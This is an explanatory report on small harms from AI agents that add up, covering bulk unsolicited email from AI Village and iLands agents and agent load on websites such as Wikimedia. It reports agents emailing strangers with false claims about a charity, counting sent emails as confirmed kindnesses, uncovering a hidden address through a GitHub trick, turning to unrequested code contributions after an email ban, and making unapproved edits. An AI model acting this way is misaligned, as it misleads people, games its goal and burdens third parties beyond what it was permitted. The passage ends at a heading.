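# Small harms from AI agents that become large in aggregate

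## What is a diffuse harm, and when do AI agents cause one?

A diffuse harm is trivial per action or per victim but significant in total. Exhaust fumes and junk mail are familiar examples, and AI agents can now cause diffuse harms too. An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools such as email, a browser or a telephone line, as well as answer in a chat. Suppose the organiser of a local history festival asks an agent to find a speaker, and the agent emails a professor the organiser has never met. The professor spends ten seconds on the message and deletes it. Hardly anyone would call that a harm, and another professor might have been glad of the invitation.

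If other people do the same, a hundred such emails in a week take up about 17 minutes of the professor's time and may push a student's question off the first screen of the inbox. A million emails to a million different people take up roughly 2,800 hours, or about 350 eight-hour working days, though no recipient loses more than ten seconds. If a thousand of those emails go to one person instead, that person loses nearly three hours, though each message is still harmless on its own. After enough of them, people may stop reading emails from strangers, including those written without an AI agent.

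The festival organiser is the agent's principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for and takes instructions from. The term comes from principal-agent theory in economics, which studies what happens when one party delegates a task to another with different information and incentives. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to software and listed four properties that make a system more of an agent: it can reach a goal without instructions on how, it affects the world with no human in between, it behaves as if it had a set objective, and it plans ahead. The first matters most here, because the organiser asked for a speaker without specifying how many professors to write to. The professor is a third party, someone other than the principal whom the agent's actions affect. A provider is a company that supplies the model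 or runs the platform on which agents work. The model and the platform can have different providers.

The professor's ten seconds are an externality, a harm to someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. Economists define externalities in different ways. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as uncompensated costs to third parties, which market prices do not reflect and which the people causing them do not fully bear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase "externality of action" for the kind that agents add. An agent's purchase changes a vendor's order book and a rival's revenue, though neither business took part in the delegation behind it. Liability can make whoever caused a harm bear its cost, but only if someone can trace the harm to an actor. This is difficult even with one purchase, and a million emails from a hundred thousand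 principals have no single actor behind them.

The same work also gives a formula for expected harm, which multiplies the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act and how far the error spreads, then sums the result over every party the action reaches. The formula suits accidents, but it gives zero for the festival email. Nothing failed, because the agent did what the organiser asked, yet the email still took up the professor's time.

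Many of these harms fall on a commons, a shared resource that many can use and that each use depletes or crowds. Server capacity, attention and trust are examples. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gives the classic account. A herder who adds an animal to an open pasture keeps nearly the whole gain, +1, and bears only a fraction of the −1 in lost grazing, because all the herders share the loss. Among 100 herders with equal shares, that fraction is 0.01. Every herder therefore has a reason to add another animal, and they keep doing so until the pasture fails. Hardin also described the reverse case, in which people put something into the commons, from sewage to "distracting and unpleasant advertising signs". Unsolicited email is an example of this reverse case. Critics have pointed out that law limited who could graze on real common land, and Hardin later remarked that the title should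 have said "unregulated commons", which is closer to an inbox that accepts mail from anyone.

### Four shapes of total harm

The total harm from a million acts depends on how the harm adds up. If n acts in some period do a total harm of H(n), the average harm is H(n)/n. The marginal harm is the extra harm from one more act when n are already under way, or H(n + 1) − H(n). The figures that follow are illustrative.

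Attention is the simple case, in which harm is proportional to volume. Each email takes about the same amount of its reader's time whether it is the only one sent that day or one of a million, so the harm from n emails is H(n) = a × n, with a = 10 seconds in the festival example.

In a queue, harm rises faster than volume. Say n callers ring a clinic's only phone line at opening time and each call takes t minutes. The second caller waits t minutes and the third waits 2t, and the total waiting comes to H(n) = t × n(n − 1)/2. With three-minute calls, 10 callers wait 135 minutes between them and 20 callers wait 570, more than four times as long. (Where calls arrive at random through the day, waits climb very steeply as the line nears its capacity.)

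A server can take on more traffic with no visible effect until it reaches a threshold and fails. In the simplest model, the harm H(n) is 0 when n is at most the capacity C, and D when n exceeds C. For example, a site might handle 1,000 requests per second but, at 1,001, go down for an hour in which 50,000 people wanted to use it. Real servers usually slow down before they stop, so the harm begins earlier but still rises sharply near capacity. Agents are poorly placed to stay below such a limit. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies agents that must repeatedly decide whether to try for a shared resource, without knowing that it has a capacity limit or how many other agents there are. An agent that loads web pages for one principal is in much the same position.

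Trust wears away gradually. Let T be the share of people who read messages from strangers at the start, and suppose each batch of a thousand agent emails removes a fraction d of whatever share is left. After n batches, the share has fallen by H(n) = T × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ). If T is 40% and d is 1%, a hundred batches bring the share down to about 15%, and two hundred to about 5%. A queue clears once the calls stop, but readers who have given up on strangers' mail may stay away for a long time, which makes every later sender's messages less likely to be read.

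| Shape | Acts so far | Average harm so far | Harm of the next act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (attention) | 1,000,000 emails | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Faster than volume (queue) | 20 calls | 28.5 minutes of waiting | 60 minutes of waiting |
| Threshold (server) | 1,000 requests in one second | none | 50,000 lost visits |
| Gradual depletion (trust) | 100 batches of emails | 0.25 percentage points per batch | 0.15 percentage points |

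The last two columns match only for attention. In the queue, the average includes the early calls that met a short line, while the twenty-first call adds three minutes for each of the twenty already there, or an hour in total. The total is the same wherever the new call lands in the line. If it gets through first, the people behind it bear the whole hour.

After the server crashes, the average harm is about 50 lost visits per request, but no single request did that amount of harm. Any thousand of them would have done no damage, and which one came last was an accident of timing. Whether the others share the blame is an ethical question. With trust, the earliest batches do the most harm. The first lowers trust by 0.4 percentage points, and later ones lower it by less because fewer trusting readers remain. Someone who starts sending late can truthfully say that one more batch hardly changes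 anything, because most of the damage is already done.

So nobody can work out the harm of an act from the act alone. Hardin argued that whether an act is morally acceptable depends on how crowded or depleted the commons already is. A plainsman who killed a bison only for its tongue wasted little when the herds were vast, but doing so with a few thousand animals left is appalling. Likewise, the same email from an agent can be harmless in one year and harmful in another.

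### What agents change

People could always send unwanted email by hand, and scripts have sent bulk mail and loaded web pages for decades, but the effort required often limited the volume. Someone who has to write each invitation will approach two or three professors, but an agent writes the fortieth as easily as the first. Chan and colleagues expected more agentic systems to do tasks more cheaply because they need less human intervention. Scripts also took little effort per use, but someone had to write one for each site or mailing. An agent with a browser can work on sites that nobody prepared it for.

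One instruction can also produce many acts over a long time. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes always-on assistants that watch for apartments across websites, or keep looking for sales leads as a user's business grows. The user may never learn how many pages the assistant loaded to carry out the instruction. Some people also run several agents at the same time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

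Many of these agents run on the same model, so ten thousand of them may put the same professor at the top of the list, while ten thousand organisers working by hand would pick different professors at different times. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) point out in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* that even a shared forecast of what others will do can align such agents' choices.

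This matters mainly because agents do more than read data. The broadest evidence comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to software and data. A language model sorted the tools into perception tools (which read data), reasoning tools (which analyse it) and action tools (which change something outside the agent, such as by sending an email or editing a file). Human checkers agreed with 81% of these labels. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of the downloads in that group were of tools that could act.

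The 65% figure is based on downloads, which measure installation rather than use, and Stein had download data for only about a fifth of the servers that host the tools. Software and IT work accounts for 90% of server downloads, and an agent that edits its own principal's code counts as acting even though it affects nobody else. So although the study is good evidence that agents have gained the means to act, it is weak evidence about how often they affect strangers. Stein warns that agents with browser and phone tools could flood government websites or emergency lines meant for people, and that agents' actions tend to be more correlated than people's because agents are trained similarly. But as of early 2026, Stein considered such structural risks "mostly theoretical".

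A very large number of people could set agents to work. The chatbot ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report that DoNews relayed in December 2026 in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The known figures for agents are much smaller. Shortly after its launch, Meta's agent Muse had just over 3 million people giving it at least one prompt a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. But agent use is growing quickly. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If a tenth of ChatGPT's paying users each had an agent email one stranger a week, strangers would receive ten million emails a week. At ten seconds per email, they would spend about 28,000 hours a week reading them.

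### What falls outside the definition

With a diffuse harm, the log of any single act looks fine. By contrast, an agent that breaks into a company's computers or deletes a live database does serious harm in a single act. Stein notes that such a deletion has already happened. Exposing hundreds of thousands of patient records harms many people, but it is still one event, and anyone who reads the log will recognise it as a disaster.

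Deliberate spam is also different, because somebody chose the total harm and could decide to stop. This is true even if each message burdens its reader no more than the festival email did and the total follows the same formulas. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) similarly distinguishes benign operators, who cause harm unintentionally, from malicious ones, who deploy an agent to cause it. The benign cases in its taxonomy are failures, such as a retry loop that never ends or a mandate as broad as "resolve all complaints". A runaway loop of harmless requests fits the definition of a diffuse harm, even though one deployment produces all of it. Neither category fits the harder case well, where a hundred thousand agents all work properly for principals who each wanted something reasonable.

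Warnings from 2023 covered both malicious and ordinary uses of AI agents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023) imagined "mal-bots", including one that a spurned lover uses to harass an ex with threatening phone calls and deliveries of food the victim is allergic to. It argued that a small minority of such users could create an "agentic tragedy of the commons", though the herders in Hardin's original tragedy mean no harm. Chan and colleagues came closer to the ordinary case, warning that even low-stakes systems could do damage through actions that seem inconsequential individually but are "destructive, long-lasting, and hard to fix" in total. Their example was a single rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

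## What happened when agents sent unsolicited email?

AI agents have already sent large numbers of emails like the festival organiser's to strangers. The two best-documented cases are AI Village, a research project with about ten agents in late 2025, and iLands, a commercial platform with thousands of agents in September 2026. Most of the emails were polite, and nobody involved seems to have wanted to flood inboxes.

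### AI Village

The US nonprofit Sage started AI Village in April 2025. Each agent has a computer, internet access and a Gmail account, and shares a group chat with the others. Staff set the agents a goal, usually for a week or more, and then mostly leave them alone to see what they do.

Two of the agents' goals that autumn were to reduce global poverty and to create a popular daily puzzle game. They built a benefits eligibility checker and later a word game. Four of the agents, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, then promoted these by email. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a post on the project's blog, reports that they tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. The agents had made up most of the addresses, and only a few dozen emails reached a person.

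Most of the 300 emails contained false claims. Heifer International, the only charity to answer, turned the agents down twice. One agent still told the others that the reply was "social proof", and agents later claimed in emails that the charity was rolling the tool out worldwide. The blog post treated all this as an honesty problem, and Sage let the agents keep emailing strangers.

On 22 December, Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, gave ten agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a page on Sage's own website, reproduces his message. He asked for "as many (and as wonderful!)" acts as they could manage by the end of the week, and advised them to split up and try different things. He did not mention email. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. Taken literally, this condition would have kept the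 count low, because few strangers write back. It would also have burdened the recipient of each counted act with writing a reply. But the agents recorded an act as verified once Gmail showed that their email had been sent.

On the first day, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 thank-you emails and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. On the second day, they sent 31 and 12, respectively. The running count was 118 after three days and 157 on Christmas Day. AI Digest's account puts the total in the hundreds, but a Claude model wrote it, and it carries a warning about possible errors. The account mentions one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

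One of the Christmas Day emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go and of UTF-8, the web's standard way of encoding text. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the sequence from logs that the project publishes:

- **18:37 UTC:** Claude Opus 4.5 noted that it had found Pike's address. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, lets users hide their email addresses, but adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change reveals its author's. The agent typed the address into Gmail before its session ended.
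- **18:39:** In a new session, it checked the address and typed a subject line thanking Pike for "Decades of Unix Innovation".
- **18:42:** It had typed six paragraphs about Pike's career but had not yet clicked Send.
- **18:43:** It sent the email, saw Gmail's "Message sent" notice, and checked that the number of emails in its Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59.

The log entries span about six minutes. Pike was the third person the agent emailed that morning, after the language designers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum. The agent sent the emails about 15 minutes apart, then began to consider a fourth recipient. The email to Pike was courteous and accurate enough, and it ended with a notice that the sender was an AI system.

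Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Pike was angry mostly at the AI industry, for using resources and, in Pike's view, damaging society. Other recipients complained directly to the agents. Van Rossum wrote "Stop," and the software developer Dan Abramov told them that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'".

Willison objected that Sage had let agents send unsolicited email to real people with no human review. This objection applies even to accurate emails, because it holds that a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. Binksmith replied that the time wasted would be "pretty minimal", but accepted that Pike had had a strong negative experience and that others had reacted worse than Sage expected. Binksmith also defended the experiment. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's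 Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* quotes Binksmith as saying that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

Binksmith was right about the time. At ten seconds each, 157 emails take up 26 minutes of their readers' time, and even 300 take up only 50 minutes. But that estimate leaves out the recipients' anger and covers only Sage's agents. Anyone else with ten agents and a Gmail account could correctly make the same estimate about their own emails. The value of the research doesn't settle whether the emails were justified either, because the recipients didn't choose to give their time to it.

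On 26 December Sage changed the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited email. Binksmith said Sage should probably have done so earlier, when the agents began writing to charities. The agents complied, but some had already started preparing contributions to strangers' software projects instead. Within 40 minutes Binksmith also had to forbid unrequested code changes and comments on GitHub. Willison at first thought Sage should take away the agents' email accounts, then realised that an agent with a browser could open a free account elsewhere.

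Sage later replaced the ban with an approval procedure. By June 2026, agents had to ask staff before contacting a person or posting on a website meant for people, and they had to name the recipient and supply the text. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, staff approve a request only if the message should "provide substantial value to the human recipient". Sage had found that agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents can still reply freely to anyone who writes to them first.

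### iLands

On iLands, people create AI agents that have names, profiles and memories. According to company documentation described in Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines*, the agents can have their own email addresses, research the web and contact people, subject to permissions. The founder, Kaixin Tang, put the total number of agents on the platform at more than 27,000, but iLands has not published how many of them sent email.

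The agents pay for their own computation in iLands's currency, called tokens. Tang values 1,000 tokens at about $1 of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. The average agent spends about 230 a day, so without income the starting balance would last 13 to 43 days. An agent that runs out enters "Deep Rest", a pause from which it can recover. To avoid this, agents can sell services to the platform's users or look for customers elsewhere.

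Selling inside the platform was hard. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun that had received no orders in 26 days and described looking for work as "a survival mechanic for me". The pressure was weaker than Yun's description suggests. By Tang's count, only 173 agents, fewer than one in 150, were in Deep Rest, and iLands was covering much of the computing cost.

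Even so, the scheme favours sending a lot of email. If a $20 job brings in 20,000 tokens at Tang's rate, one sale covers about 87 days of average spending. An agent that pitched one stranger a day could fail 86 times out of 87 and still break even. It is charged for its own computing but not for the time the other 86 people spend reading, so, like Hardin's herder, it keeps the gain and bears almost none of the loss.

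Many of the pitches were well targeted. In late August an agent picked out a comment by the founder of the database tool DB Pro from an online thread of more than a thousand comments, read the product's website, tracked down the founder's email address and offered a research brief. On 8 September an agent called Christopher emailed Kgomo, criticised the market position of Kgomo's publishing tool and offered to write a short memo about it. Christopher introduced itself as an AI and ended its email with "no is a complete answer". Kgomo points out that an irrelevant pitch is quick to dismiss, whereas a plausible criticism of one's own work takes some thought. Better emails may therefore take longer to deal with, and the estimate of ten seconds may be too low for them.

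*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists other offers that were less obviously useful, including offers to describe surveillance footage and to explain, for a fee, what an AI agent is. Some agents appealed to pity. Yun's profile picture looked like a child, and its email to Tangermann's publication, Futurism, dwelt on how it had tried for two weeks to earn its first $20 and failed.

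The number of emails varied widely between recipients. Futurism received more than a dozen in six weeks. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the freelance writer Ernie Smith reported more than a dozen in three days, mostly offering to do Smith's own kind of research for about $25. The highest published count is roughly 40 in about a week, some within half an hour of each other. Jeff Sebo, a New York University academic who works on AI consciousness and welfare, reported it to 404 Media, the site that published Koebler's report. Nearly all of those emails began by mentioning Sebo's research, and most asked for money in some form. These are rough counts by people who noticed a problem, many of them journalists with public addresses, so they can't be used to estimate how many emails a typical person received.

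*An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) follows one agent, Valdris, through its public activity log. On 11 September Valdris emailed the games site Rascal to advertise a five-page adventure priced at 2,500 tokens, or about $2.50. The next day it read that another site, EN World, did not accept AI-generated work, and left it alone. On 15 September it looked up contact details for three more outlets. A day later someone at Rascal, not realising that Valdris was an AI agent, wrote back to restate the site's policy against AI work, and Valdris recorded the refusal. Judging by its log, Valdris was fairly considerate, writing to one publication and checking the rules of another, but the log would not show how many other agents were writing to the same people.

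Even with such restraint, agents could together send one person as many emails as Sebo received. Suppose 27,000 agents each send one email a week, and all choose among the same 675 obvious recipients, such as well-known technology journalists and AI researchers. Each recipient then gets, on average, 27,000 ÷ 675 = 40 emails a week. The figure of 675 was chosen to match Sebo's count, and other combinations would also produce it. If only one agent in ten sent an email, for example, a list of about 68 people would give the same result.

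If each of 27,000 emails a week takes a minute to consider, recipients spend a total of 450 hours a week on them. That is one minute each if the emails go to 27,000 people, and hardly anyone would complain, but it is 40 minutes each if they go to only 675. Agents trained alike tend to pick the same people, which makes it more likely that the emails will go to the smaller group.

Tang apologised to Sebo on X and wrote that a review had "found no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", but that the burden on recipients was "just as real". The review's finding may well be true. Codega thinks Valdris's user probably told it to make and market something, but a user who does that has not chosen Rascal as a recipient, let alone arranged for 40 agents to write to one professor. Still, iLands gave agents the means to email strangers and designed the token scheme under which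 they had to earn their keep, so they had a reason to look for customers without being told to.

Tang said that iLands had added an unsubscribe option, which US anti-spam law requires for commercial email in any case, and was reviewing three further measures:

- deduplication across agents, so that many of them do not approach the same person
- rate limits on sending
- controls that let a recipient stop further contact

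By 15 September, when 404 Media published its report, Smith and Dan Goodin of the technology site Ars Technica had already documented the emails. Koebler confirmed that there was an unsubscribe link and that it could block either one sender or all of iLands. Recipients can use the link only after they have had at least one email. iLands does not appear to have announced since then that any of the other three measures is in force. Agents were still looking for work a month later, though not always by email. On 12 October an iLands agent posting as favour_ilands invited readers of its post *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* to send it claims to check, and contrasted this with emailing strangers who had never asked.

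### Who could have stopped it sooner?

In both cases the operator could have counted the emails. Sage supplied the accounts and published the logs, and the agents kept careful tallies. But the agents treated the total as a score, and Sage did not treat it as a problem until people complained. At iLands the emails came from the company's own domain, so the company could have counted how many went to each address. Deduplication was still under review in September, which suggests that the company was not yet comparing one agent's recipients with another's. Users could follow their own agents, and Sebo could count 40 emails, but neither could see all the emails being sent.

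The two operators also differed in how directly they set the goal. Neither asked for mass email, but both gave their agents a reason to send more. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, wrote for Sage that the spam happened "without human prompting". The agents did choose to use email themselves, but Binksmith had asked them for as many acts of kindness as possible. At iLands, individual users created the agents and could give them tasks, while the company decided what staying active would cost.

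Public complaints finally prompted both operators to act, but complaints are a poor guide to how much harm has occurred. The autumn emails to charities were full of false claims and led to no new rule. The Christmas emails were mostly harmless, but they went to famous programmers, and Sage changed the prompt within a day of Pike receiving his. Similarly, iLands agents wrote to journalists and to an academic with a following on X. If they had written to 27,000 people with no public following, each person would have deleted one odd email, and the company might have heard nothing.

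In both cases, a single operator could change the rules for every agent involved, which makes them easier to handle than a case in which a hundred thousand unconnected people each send an agent on an errand. Sage's approval procedure would be expensive but possible at the scale of iLands. If each agent sent one email a week and each request took a minute to review, it would need about eleven full-time reviewers. But no operator can set rules for agents that run elsewhere. In *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (2026), Koebler describes an email from Kudzu, an agent that reportedly ran on someone's laptop with instructions to earn money. It had earned nothing, and its creator had spent $147.17 on computation.

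## How much load do AI agents put on websites?

Before an agent can email a professor, it has to load web pages to find one. Each page uses a little server time, which the site's owner pays for. Automated programs now make up much of the traffic on many websites, but agents doing tasks for people are only a small part of it so far.

### Three kinds of automated traffic

- **Crawling** means copying pages in bulk, usually to train AI models. Meta's crawler Meta-ExternalAgent does this.
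- **Fetching** means loading a page because someone has just asked a chatbot a question. OpenAI's program for this is ChatGPT-User.
- **Operating a site** means clicking, logging in and filling in forms on a principal's behalf. ChatGPT's cloud browser and Meta's agent Muse both do this.

Some bots, such as Meta-WebIndexer, build a search index that a chatbot later uses to give up-to-date answers. They count as crawlers here because they load pages before any user has asked for them.

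A company controls how many pages its crawler reads. The total load from fetching and operating depends on millions of people who each want something reasonable, so these fit the definition of a diffuse harm better than crawling does. However, Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that large companies don't always have a full view of their own traffic, and that several teams may collect the same data.

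### Why rarely read pages cost more

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has described the load that crawlers put on its sites in unusual detail. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) explains that the foundation's regional data centres keep copies of recently opened pages in a cache. If the nearest centre has a copy of a page, it sends it straight to the reader. Otherwise the request goes to a core data centre, which looks up the page and sends it back, and the regional centre keeps a copy for the next reader.

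People tend to read about the same topics, so one stored copy of a page can serve many of them. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone opens, so more of their requests go to the core servers. A popular page can also add load if editors keep changing it during a major news event, because each edit makes the stored copies out of date.

While moving some of their systems, Wikimedia's engineers noticed that only a fraction of the resource-intensive traffic reaching their core data centers ran JavaScript, the code in web pages that browsers usually run. They then found that bots accounted for at least 65% of this traffic but only about 35% of page views. By those figures, a bot's page view is about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to need a core data center. This ratio is rough, because bots also make resource-intensive requests that are not page views. Bots' true share of this traffic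 may also be higher, because a bot that runs a full browser can pass for a person.

Crawlers also use up capacity that a site keeps for busy days. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the bandwidth Wikimedia used for images, video and other media grew by 50%, mostly because programs were collecting images for AI models. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, some of Wikimedia's internet connections were full, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Wikimedia says it could normally have handled such a surge. As with the server in the threshold example, the steady extra traffic did little visible harm until demand rose.

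In a comment on the article, a Wikipedia editor, HaeB, objected that Wikimedia was partly responsible because it had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade. Anyone who wanted all the files had to request them one by one. Mueller replied that scrapers (programs that copy content from websites) also took material that Wikimedia did offer in bulk, because their operators prefer tools that work on any site. A bulk download would therefore help considerate users but probably wouldn't stop most of the scraping.

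A year later, Tweed (2026) called the load "unsustainable" in *New global API rate limits* and announced caps on requests through Wikimedia's APIs, the interfaces that programs use. About a third of those requests came from unidentified sources.

### Why small sites suffer first

Wikimedia serves about 25 billion page views a month, or roughly 9,600 a second. A crawler that loads ten pages a second adds about 0.1% to that. If a small site has one server that can build ten pages a second, the same crawler uses all of its capacity. Small sites may also have no regional caches and nobody on call to find the cause of an overload. Some have many rarely read pages; a site that hosts code, for example, may have a separate page for every past version of every file.

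In January 2025, so many of OpenAI's crawlers visited Triplegangers, a company that sells 3D models, that its online shop went down, according to readprocessor's *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable*. That same month, the news site LWN said scrapers were slowing it for everyone, according to heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia*. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes similar trouble at many open-source projects, including the code-hosting platform SourceHut. These cases are good evidence that automated traffic can overwhelm small sites, but they all involved crawlers or scrapers, so they are not evidence about agents that do tasks for users.

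### What network operators have measured

The most recent figures come from DataDome, which sells protection against bots and so benefits when website owners worry about them. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that what DataDome calls AI agent traffic to its customers' sites grew by 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, to nearly 25 billion requests. Meta's two crawlers made 12.4 billion of them.

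DataDome's label covers all three kinds of traffic, but its figures can be used to split them roughly. Browser-based agents made 58.2 million requests in September, while AI traffic of all kinds averaged about 8.3 billion requests a month that quarter. The share for fetching can only be estimated for the previous quarter, using ChatGPT-User's traffic. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) lists ChatGPT-User as the busiest AI bot in the first quarter, ahead of a Meta crawler with 3.1 billion requests. ChatGPT-User's traffic then fell by 6%, so it must have made at least 2.9 billion of the second quarter's 17.7 billion requests.

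| Kind of traffic | Requests on DataDome's network | Share of AI requests |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling, Meta only | 12.4 billion, July to September | 49.7% |
| Fetching, ChatGPT-User only | at least 2.9 billion, April to June | at least 16% |
| Operating a site, all detected browser agents | 58.2 million, September | about 0.7% |

So browser agents would have to make over 140 times as many requests to match the rest of the AI traffic. But their requests rose from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September, and more than tripled even excluding Muse, which became fully available on 22 September. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*, attributes 27.4 million of the September requests to ChatGPT's cloud browser and 19.5 million to Muse's first nine days.

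DataDome's second-quarter report covers traffic from more than 400 businesses, which are unlikely to be typical of the web. Growth in the count may also partly reflect new customers. But data from other companies show a similar pattern. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports findings from the security firm HUMAN Security that training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI traffic, and that traffic from agents that click and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year. That is about an 80-fold rise, which is easier to reach from a very small base. Meta accounted for about 60% of AI crawler traffic in the third quarter of 2025 on the network of Fastly, which delivers web content for other companies (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

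Estimates of all bot traffic, including search engines and attackers, vary more. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects millions of websites, says bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026, and Thales put bot traffic at 53% in its 2026 report. Fastly's figure for late 2025 was 29% of all requests. Each company sees only its own customers' traffic, and they count different things. A person's browser usually requests many images and scripts with each page, so people make up a larger share of all requests than of page requests. None of these percentages measures the load from AI. On one DataDome customer's site, AI traffic was 9.75% of the total over 30 days, according to TechIntelPro's *DataDome Report Finds Most Organizations Flying Blind* (2026).

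### An outage that agents may have worsened

In May 2026, heavy automated traffic disrupted the Wikidata Query Service for almost four days. Researchers and developers use the service to search Wikidata, Wikimedia's free database of facts. A query can take much more work than opening a stored page, because the database may have to compute a new answer.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), the engineers' own record, reports that scrapers overloaded the database, which then began rejecting updates from Wikimedia's own software as well as outside queries. At the peak, half of the outside queries timed out, and six servers were answering from data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

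On the Friday, engineers limited the heaviest users they could find in a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites. A scraper that sends 1,000 queries appears only about eight times in such a sample. They did not find one scraper until Monday, when they searched the service's own logs. Once they limited it too, timeouts returned to normal. The earlier limits had also restricted legitimate users.

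In October, Wikimedia said that agents operated by OpenAI had sent its servers millions of requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to this service, and might have contributed to the outage. The engineers didn't name any company in their record, and Wikimedia has not said whether the scraper they missed was OpenAI's. The service was already fragile because it relied on database software that its developers had abandoned in 2018. OpenAI's agents also made unapproved test edits on Wikimedia sites, so this was not a case of people using agents for ordinary tasks. At most, the incident suggests that agents can add enough load to matter on a weak system.

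### From one user's requests to a monthly bill

Suppose 100 million people, roughly the number who pay for ChatGPT, each have an agent that opens ten Wikimedia pages a week while running ordinary errands. The agents would open a billion pages a week, or about 4.3 billion a month. Based on Wikimedia's figures, that would increase its page views by 17%.

The extra load depends on which pages the agents open. Bots currently account for 35% of the 25 billion monthly views, or 8.75 billion, and for 65% of the resource-intensive requests. If the agents read as widely as those bots, they add 4.3 ÷ 8.75 × 65%, or about 32%, to the resource-intensive traffic. If they choose pages as people do, they add 4.3 ÷ 16.25 × 35%, or about 9%. Both estimates treat every resource-intensive request as a page view.

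Estimating the cost in dollars also requires assuming that 5% of people's page views reach the core, which implies about 17% for bots given Wikimedia's traffic shares, and that every thousand requests to the core cost 10 cents. Those requests would then cost about $232,000 a month before the agents arrive. The agents would add about $75,000 a month if they read like bots, or $22,000 if they read like people. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of a cent per user per month, so no user would have reason to think that their own agent costs Wikimedia anything.

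A different price per request would change the dollar amounts but not the percentages. The bill also excludes staff time, although Mueller and colleagues describe constant disruption for the engineers who have to block crawlers.

Agents that look up what their users would have looked up themselves may stay close to the lower figure. But on a shop's site, each request may create more load. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 8.9% of requests went to forms, logins, shopping carts and similar pages. A site often has to build these pages separately for each visitor, so it can't serve them from a cache.

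### What the counts leave out

All these measurements depend on telling bots from people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon give separate names to their bots for training, search and fetching, but agents that use an ordinary browser don't carry those names. Other programs impersonate known bots. In January and February 2026, DataDome caught 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler. That was only about 0.2% of the AI traffic it counted, but the figure leaves out any impostors DataDome didn't detect.

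Bots that pass as people may be a larger problem. heise online's article *Wikipedia* describes an apparent rise in the site's human readership in May and June 2025, much of it from Brazil. After updating its detection system, Wikimedia concluded that much of the increase came from bots built to look like people. Detected browser agents make up only about 0.7% of DataDome's AI traffic, so if undetected ones equaled another 1% of that traffic, the total from browser agents would more than double. Detection systems also make the opposite mistake. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which they wrongly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic.

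A site also can't tell from request counts how many human visits agents have replaced. If an agent opens the same two pages its user would have opened, the load hardly changes, although the site may lose a chance to show an advertisement or ask for a donation. If the agent opens ten pages instead, the site serves eight more. Measuring the added load requires knowing what the user would have done without an agent.

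The counts also don't show how much of the load comes from agents and how much from crawlers. DataDome counts requests, and a request for a cached page may put far less load on a server than one that fills in a form. Wikimedia separates out its resource-intensive traffic, but its 65% figure covers all bots together.

### When the visitor is a customer

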